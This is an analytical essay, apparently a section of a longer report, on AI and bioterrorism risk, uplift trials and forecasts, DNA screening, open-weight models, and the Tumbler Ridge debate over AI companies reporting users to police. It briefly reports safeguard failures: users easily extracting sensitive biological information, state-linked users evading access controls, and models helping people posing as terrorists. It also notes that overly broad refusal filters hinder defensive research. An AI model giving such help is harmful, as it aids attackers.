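Developers have mostly stopped waiting for proof that their models are dangerous before adding safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards than before when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because small trials had shown that AI notably helped novices. Its latest models also restrict answers to biological questions when people could misuse the information. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a framework to prevent the misuse of its models for biological weapons.

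These companies have in effect shifted the burden of proof, as the Bush administration did with Iraq. The precaution is much less risky here, because refusing to answer a question does not kill anyone. But refusals can slow useful research. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that the information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Filters that are too broad will therefore hinder some of the people who work on defences.

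GovAI argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This is sensible because a good trial takes months to plan and run, and companies have usually released better models by the time its results appear. Hong and colleagues, for example, published their results six months after their trial ended.

Some developers also measure how much a new model adds to the help people can already get. In November 2026 the company Reflection reported a small trial that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the result was not statistically significant and the trial covered only one pathogen. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

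This comparison can mislead if every developer uses the latest rival as the baseline. Suppose each new model is 5% more helpful to an attacker than the one before. Each release looks nearly harmless, but after fifteen releases the help available to an attacker has about doubled. Comparing every model with the internet alone would show the total help it adds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. But Mythos was best known for finding flaws in software. One expert quoted by Chivers warned of a coming "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", which implies that it has not happened yet.

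### Is this time different?

Peter Bergen thinks that fears of terrorists using unconventional weapons were hype twenty years ago but are not hype now. In his September 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, he argues that terrorists failed to build effective unconventional weapons because of high barriers, which AI and new biological techniques will probably lower. He also expects terrorists to have the education to take advantage of this. In 2006 he and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or a technical subject.

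This is some evidence against Amodei's hope that people with ability rarely have the motive. However, the most popular subject among the 79 was engineering, not biology, and people who carry out major attacks are probably better educated than other terrorists. Bergen also cites the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, so it is better evidence that terrorists will use AI than that they will use it for biological weapons.

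Bergen is less convincing when he says that the danger feels real this time because the warnings come from the leaders of AI companies and not from politicians. These leaders know their models well, but they also have commercial interests. It is hard to tell whether those interests lead them to overstate or understate the danger, since a warning can advertise a product's power but can also invite regulation. In the warning he quotes, the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, say that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. That result comes from written tests, which are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

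Sceptics place more weight on how terrorists behave. In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin accept that AI makes propaganda and planning more efficient but find limited evidence that it fundamentally changes terrorism. Byman and Subrahmanian observe in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists favour guns, bombs and vehicles because these are cheap and reliable. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as unconventional ones for the same reason.

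These arguments concern the willing fraction. They are strong arguments about most terrorists, but a catastrophe would need only one exceptional group like Aum. Byman and Subrahmanian also say that terrorists are capable of adopting technology that others have developed. If AI made biological weapons cheap and reliable, terrorists' preference for cheap and reliable methods would no longer be a reason to expect them to avoid these weapons.

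Scientists disagree too. Many think current precautions are sufficient, according to the MIT Technology Review article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI creates a biological weapon", 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or that it will increase that risk within two to three years. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that these experts worried most about AI helping less skilled people and countries.

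So far, the public evidence of worrying use is mostly about people who were already capable, though novices may be harder to notice or less persistent. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The users were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), and Anthropic linked significant research of this kind to "state actors of concern". It did not see the cases as a sign of an imminent attack, and it said that intent is hard to determine because the same research can be useful or harmful.

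### From uplift to a probability

An uplift trial can show whether more people are becoming capable of a biological attack, but not how many of them would carry one out or how many people they would kill. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Stephen Turner, who has worked in biodefence for about 15 years, examines how far existing tests are from an estimate of real-world danger.

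One way to fill the gap is to ask forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They first asked them to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial, before anyone knew it. The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

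| | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the result could be due to chance, but it resembles the pessimism of the experts in the Lugar survey.

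Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the result of the trial. Only 65 people answered the second time, of whom 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

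The forecasts behind the median varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, 200 times as high. For a decision based on expected harm, the average, which depends mostly on the higher forecasts, may be a better guide than the median. For example, forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% have a median of 0.3% but an average of more than 0.4%.

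The survey is more useful for showing how much uplift would matter. Forecasters said that if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year to expected losses. A government that believed these numbers could justify spending up to that much each year on measures that cancelled the increase.

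Fivefold uplift only slightly more than doubles the forecast. If all the danger came from novices like those in the trial, and the risk rose in proportion to their success, the forecast should rise fivefold. The smaller increase would make sense if such novices accounted for about a third of the risk, and accidents, experts and governments for the rest. The forecasters did not give that breakdown, but it is consistent with the question, which included accidents.

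They did not expect such a large effect soon. After they saw the 2025 result, their median prediction for people with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions are easy to check, but the forecast for 2028 is not, because a year without an outbreak would be almost equally likely whether the true risk was 0.005% or 1%.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. These are an improvement on warnings like the WMD Commission's, which were too vague to score, but they can be conclusively tested only if an attack happens. They can help people decide which mistakes to correct first, but are little help in estimating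 how likely an attack is.

### Speculation with underwriters

Insurers already have to price the risk of attacks that have never happened. Under a US terrorism insurance law, the government asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar exercises for AI, held regularly and on a larger scale.

In their method, one team imagines disasters in detail, including what would cause them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then independently estimate each disaster's likelihood and cost. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the teams repeat the process as they learn more. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round should move some disasters from the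 third group to the second.

The simplest calculation of expected harm multiplies the number of disasters per year by the average loss from each. It assumes that the size of the losses does not depend on how often disasters occur. For a disaster that has never occurred, an estimate based only on past losses would be zero. Suppose instead that a team describes three disasters, and underwriters assign them these numbers.

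| Imagined disaster | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| B | 1 in 200 | $50 billion | $250 million |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.3 billion a year, which is a better guide than zero if the inputs are reasonable. But more than three-quarters of it comes from C, the disaster the underwriters know least about. If they had put its probability at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the total would have been $400 million. The method shows how much the total depends on that estimate, so people can argue about one specific number, but it does not supply the evidence to settle the argument.

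Keeping the two teams apart matters because a vivid story tends to seem likely. But each added detail can only make the story less probable, since more things have to happen as described. An underwriter who did not write the story should be less attached to it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore think their method could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

The total could still be too high if several scenarios describe the same danger in different words, or too low if nobody thought of the worst one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this deep uncertainty. As with Ćirković's map of dangerous technologies, parts of the work might also have to stay secret, which would prevent outsiders from checking the estimates.

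### Checks at a few points

Governments and companies can build safeguards into AI models and check who is using the most sensitive features and who is buying DNA, all without watching everyone. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask customers whose orders match for evidence of a legitimate purpose.

When plotters are rare, checking a small group works much better than checking a large one. Suppose ten plotters use an AI service with 500 million users, and all ten must also buy from DNA suppliers with 200,000 customers. Suppose also that a test flags every plotter and 1% of everyone else.

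| | AI service | DNA suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 5 million | 2,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 200 |

The test is equally accurate in both cases, but it works better at the suppliers because far fewer innocent people use them. Staff could call 2,000 customers and ask what their orders are for. These customers also expect to give a name and an institution, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may not want anyone to know.

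The safeguards on models reduce privacy more than it first appears. A filter can refuse a dangerous question without recording who asked it, but Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that protecting this material will require signals "to verify user legitimacy" and enough stored data to identify misuse. A company that keeps everyone's conversations so that it can search them later has built something like the NSA's telephone database, except that it contains what people said. Keeping records only for people who apply for access to advanced biology features would be less intrusive. Companies also have to decide what to do about a user who seems dangerous, including whether to tell the police.

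Present safeguards are far from perfect. Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite the safeguards. Anthropic admits that some of the state-linked users that worry it most "routinely evade" its access controls. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help to people posing as terrorists. Nobody tried to carry out the advice, so the pilot measured how often the safeguards failed but not how much danger resulted.

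American law requires little of this. Gounder notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily in its five cases, and finds gaps in the rules on AI safety, DNA screening and risky research. AI companies consult federal officials about dangerous capabilities only if they choose to, though more and more experts want the government to review powerful models. A 2024 White House framework made federal research money conditional on buying DNA from companies that screen their orders, and an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version. Such a condition doesn't apply to buyers who receive no federal research money. In August 2026, European Union regulators gained powers under the AI Act that forecasters considered a plausible way to restrict a model.

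Waiting for an attack before writing the rules could harm privacy as well as safety. The article in Breaking Defense predicts that a major attack involving AI could bring mandatory data collection and surveillance. Carter and colleagues feared a similar response in 1998, and something similar happened with telephone records after 2001.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these checks depend on a company running the model and being able to see who uses it. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, so no company can verify the user, keep records or close an account.

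*Guardrails Under Test* says that people can probably remove the safeguards from every such model. It describes the release of these models as potentially irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that discovers a danger in a model it runs itself can correct it the same day, as Amazon corrected its model before launch. Once the company has published a model's weights, it can correct only the next version.

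Researchers can study and adapt open models, and people can use them without sending private questions to a company, so restricting them would also take away some privacy. The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when tests show that the model adds little to what an attacker could already do. But the tests have to account for what people will do with the model over several years, as tools improve and users gain practice, and the 2025 laboratory trial shows that even a large test can give uncertain results. A developer that is unsure has a good reason to wait, because publication is permanent.

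DNA screening would remain useful even if every model were open, because it doesn't depend on where a customer got advice. It would work best as a legal requirement for all suppliers, since a supplier that screens voluntarily must pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't screen.

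## Tumbler Ridge: when should an AI company report its users?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 other people were wounded. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about violence and decided not to tell the police.

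The Tumbler Ridge attack was a mass shooting. Catastrophic terrorism would kill more than a thousand times as many people, but the case is relevant because OpenAI was already searching private conversations for signs of rare violence. Unlike the NSA's telephone programme, which hardly ever found anyone, OpenAI's search found the future attacker, and the difficulty was deciding what to do about her.

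### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the test for a referral. A possible attacker could therefore tell that someone was watching, but nobody else was warned. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

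By the time of the letter, two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI had loosened its test. Staff could now judge that a user posed a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new test the company would refer the June 2025 account.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the test had changed, but the company did not answer. If the looser test was in place before February, reviewing old cases under it might have caught this one. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said OpenAI had agreed to re-examine accounts it had already flagged, but that the company did not confirm this to a reporter.

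### What the lawsuits allege

The Associated Press (2026) reported in March that the parents of a critically wounded girl were suing OpenAI. Seven families sued in San Francisco in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on September 2. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September plaintiffs also allege that the public relations team overruled the investigators.

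OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved, or that public relations played any part. The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it. The rest of the allegation is compatible with O'Leary's account, since the investigators could have thought the threat credible while somebody more senior judged it not imminent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

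The province and the local school board filed their own lawsuit on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The plaintiffs want to recover what they spent on policing, health care and replacing the school, but they name no figure, according to the security consultant P. K. Sharma's analysis of the 39-page complaint, *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). British Columbia had special statutes to rely on when it sued tobacco and opioid companies, but this time it relies on California's common law. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, by a Canadian lawyer, calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real.

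No court has ruled on any of these claims. OpenAI wants the victims' cases moved to Canada, where most of the witnesses are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). British Columbia's premier accuses the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province's attorney general says OpenAI also refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province plans to amend its complaint once it has the conversations, so it has apparently had to argue its case without the main evidence.

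The claim about one telephone call may be the hardest to prove. The police would have needed grounds to act in June 2025, and their action would have had to stay effective for eight months.

### A duty like a therapist's

The province's first claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

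The argument for extending it is that the company may be the only one to see the warning, and that a phone call is a small burden compared with the loss of eight lives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks companies should have to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

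But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can explain at the first session what will not stay confidential. OpenAI's reviewers are reading the words of a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. Reporting a threat may also fail to protect anyone. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did call the campus police, but they questioned the student and let him go, and nobody warned the woman. If a user names no victim, the police are usually the only people a company can tell, and they may also decide to let the user go.

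California later narrowed the therapists' duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A rule like this is easier to follow, but it could fail to cover a person who talks about killing without saying whom.

A duty to warn also affects how closely companies monitor their users. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and report threats, then did it carelessly. If courts accept that claim, a company that promises to monitor its users will take on a legal risk that a rival can avoid by monitoring nobody. A duty to search would remove the rival's advantage, but it would require every company to read everyone's conversations. American law requires companies to report the images of child sexual abuse they find, but not to look for them. A similar rule for threats would protect privacy better than a duty to search, but a company could avoid having to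 report threats by not looking for them.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process. Software flags conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user, or pass it on for a fuller investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal bans and other enforcement decisions.

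The company's earlier wording was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. The new version adds "credible" but leaves out "serious" and "physical", so on its face it also covers lesser harms.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The policy does not require Anthropic to make such reports, and the harm need not be imminent. Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, reports that the policy took effect on September 10. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies do not specify who decides whether to report, how quickly, by what threshold,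 or what happens to conversations that reviewers read but do not report.

Three of Anthropic's referrals have become public:

| Where and when | What the user reportedly wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August 2026 | A threat against Anthropic's chief executive | Ban, but no arrest or charge by September 4 |
| Florida, September 2026 | A threat to shoot people at a sheriff's office | Arrest and a felony charge |
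| South Korea, reported in December 2026 | A threat against Anthropic's headquarters | A police visit that found nothing dangerous |

According to the Florida arrest report, software flagged the woman's messages and a human review team passed them to the police. She told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The man in San Francisco said he had been joking. Neither seems to have had a chance to explain before the police became involved. Users can appeal to the company afterwards to have their accounts restored, but the report to the police cannot be withdrawn that way.

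Reports to the police can also be slow. Brinsa writes that the San Francisco user made his threat on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. If the danger had been imminent, the call could easily have come too late.

The American Prospect reports that Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the messages themselves, citing its policy. This protected the user's privacy but made it harder for officers to tell a joke from a plan. In the Korean case, however, the company shared messages with the FBI, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

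Two of the three threats were against Anthropic itself. The company uses what it calls a "person-of-interest process" to track people who worry it. It has reason to do so, because guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed, days after the August messages. But its response to these two threats is a poor guide to how it treats threats against strangers, because people tend to be more cautious when they or their colleagues are the target.

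O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, but neither her letter nor the rules OpenAI published two months later give the number of accounts the company flags, reviews or refers. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the known cases are typical.

### What a lower threshold would cost

Lowering the threshold would catch more attackers and send the police to more innocent people. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 accounts in a year, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict threshold, reviewers refer 100 accounts, including those of four attackers. With a loose one, they refer 2,000, including those of eight attackers. In the last column, half of the attackers have heard about the loose threshold and moved to a service that nobody monitors.

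| | Strict | Loose | Loose, after half the attackers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Innocent people referred | 96 | 1,992 | 1,992 |
| Innocent people per attacker | 24 | 249 | 498 |

Before anyone leaves, the loose threshold catches four more attackers but also 1,896 more innocent people, or 474 for each attacker. If each attack would kill eight people, preventing one would be worth $52 million at $6.5 million a life. If a police visit always prevented the attack, the loose threshold would be worthwhile unless a mistaken visit did more than about $110,000 of harm to the person visited. If a visit prevented only one attack in ten, the limit would be about $11,000. A frightening visit and a lasting police record might well do that much harm, and an arrest certainly could.

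Once half the attackers have left, the loose threshold catches the same number as the strict one but reports twenty times as many innocent people. Attackers can switch to what Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, calls the "near-endless chatbot options now on the market", or to downloaded models, which no company can monitor. Still, many attackers may not think to switch. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

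People who are not dangerous may leave too, or keep quiet. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because it seems private. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to calm such users and point them to help, but users who fear a visit from the police may tell nobody. As with the telephone records, this chilling effect is hard to measure. OpenAI has tried to limit it for people thinking of suicide, whose conversations it treats separately from threats against others.

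### When software can read everything

Most private conversations used to be safe from strangers partly because reading them was expensive. Suppose an AI service has a billion conversations a day, and a person paid $30 an hour needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would cost $2.5 billion a day and take about ten million full-time readers. If software can read a conversation for a tenth of a cent, the cost falls to $1 million a day.

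Under the expected-value test for searches, a person should read a conversation if the chance that doing so would prevent an eight-death attack is more than about one in 21 million. If software does the reading, the threshold falls to one in 52 billion, which would justify reading practically everything if the loss of privacy counted for nothing. Since cost no longer limits how many conversations a company can read, any limit has to come from a rule.

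Software can also combine remarks from months of conversations and infer things the user never said. OpenAI says some risks become clear only from a pattern across one long conversation or several. Its looser test allows a referral even when a user has not spelled out a plan, which may catch people whom a search for explicit threats would miss. But an inference is harder to contest than a quotation, because the user cannot point to the sentence that reviewers misunderstood.

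Some people who expect AI to end privacy think resistance will fail, because fear of terrorism is strong enough to bring in mass surveillance, which will then spread to other uses. They would rather change how governments use the information they collect. Laws that nearly everyone breaks would have to match how people behave, since perfect enforcement of an unrealistic speed limit would punish almost every driver. Society would also have to tolerate more harmless but unusual behavior, and someone would have to oversee the people doing the surveillance.

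Their opponents reply that this depends on governments continuing to want what their citizens want. When a government stops doing so, the difficulty of gathering information gives people some protection, including dissidents who need to organise before the authorities notice them. They also doubt that accepting surveillance for one purpose makes it inevitable for others. The history of the telephone records supports both sides, since other agencies asked for the data but the NSA mostly refused.

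A program could in principle intrude very little if, like Garfinkel's sniffer dog, it checked every conversation and revealed only the few that contain a serious threat. But explosives have a reliable smell, whereas a threat can look like a joke, a diary entry or a scene from a novel. Reviewers therefore have to read many harmless conversations, and the company keeps records that others may later demand.

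### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot services to disclose their thresholds for reporting crises, and would create a commission that could audit and fine them, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. If users express an intention to harm, operators would also have to direct them to crisis services, according to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*.

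Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* opposes the bill, focusing on section 51. That section would require services to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, and would expose some conversations to police review. The article argues that companies could comply only by monitoring everything, which would discourage people from discussing history, extremism or mental illness. The first claim is hard to dispute, because a company cannot interrupt a conversation that no person or program is reading. But OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor conversations, so for their users the bill would mainly change what happens after a conversation is flagged.

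The bill would also ban children under 16 from some social media, a limit that would not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was 18. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that restricting access does not settle what AI companies should do when they detect alarming behaviour by users of any age.

In early December the bill was before a House of Commons committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had said in September that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill, according to The Canadian Press (*Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026).

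The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty was designed for services that store what users post, so it is less certain how far it covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

### Should the threshold depend on the scale of the harm?

It seems reasonable to report a possible plot to kill 100,000 people on weaker evidence than a plot to kill eight. The simplest rule that does this is to report a user whenever the expected deaths reach a fixed threshold. If a 1% chance of an eight-death attack is enough for a report, the threshold is 0.08 expected deaths, and an attack that would kill 100,000 reaches it at a chance of only one in 1.25 million. If one user in a million were planning such an attack, the company would have to report every user, including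 those who had said nothing suspicious. The rule repeats the one percent doctrine's mistake of substituting the size of the feared harm for evidence about the person.

A better rule would relax the requirement that an attack be imminent when the potential harm is large, but would always require a credible threat. Imminence is a poor test for large plots because they can take a long time to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for years, and even the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI's review. A law could require companies to report specific evidence that a user intends to kill, and let them wait for signs of imminence only when the feared attack is small. It could also set a minimum level of evidence for reporting, regardless of how many lives seem to be at stake.

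Such a rule would miss a skilled plotter who never mentions a motive. Anthropic found it hard to determine the intentions of the scientists in its five biological cases, and a student with an ordinary question about a disease may look much like the plotter. If companies lowered the standard of evidence enough to catch the plotter, they would also report many students, so checks on people who order DNA are a better protection against such plotters.

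Keeping the rule narrow would be harder than writing it. Reviewers cannot measure from a conversation how likely a user is to become violent, so in practice they apply whatever threshold they feel able to defend afterwards. Failing to report someone who then kills is a public mistake, and OpenAI has faced 38 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge in one court alone, whereas hardly anyone hears about a report on someone harmless. Companies therefore have a strong reason to report more and more people, even if the written rule stays the same.

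Parliament could counter that pressure by making companies publish how many people they report and how often the police find nothing. The commission that Bill C-34 would create could inspect samples of both the reports and the cases that reviewers dismissed. The law could also bar the police from using a report for anything except preventing the violence it describes. Otherwise, a system that people accepted because of school shootings could soon be used to find drug users and illegal immigrants.
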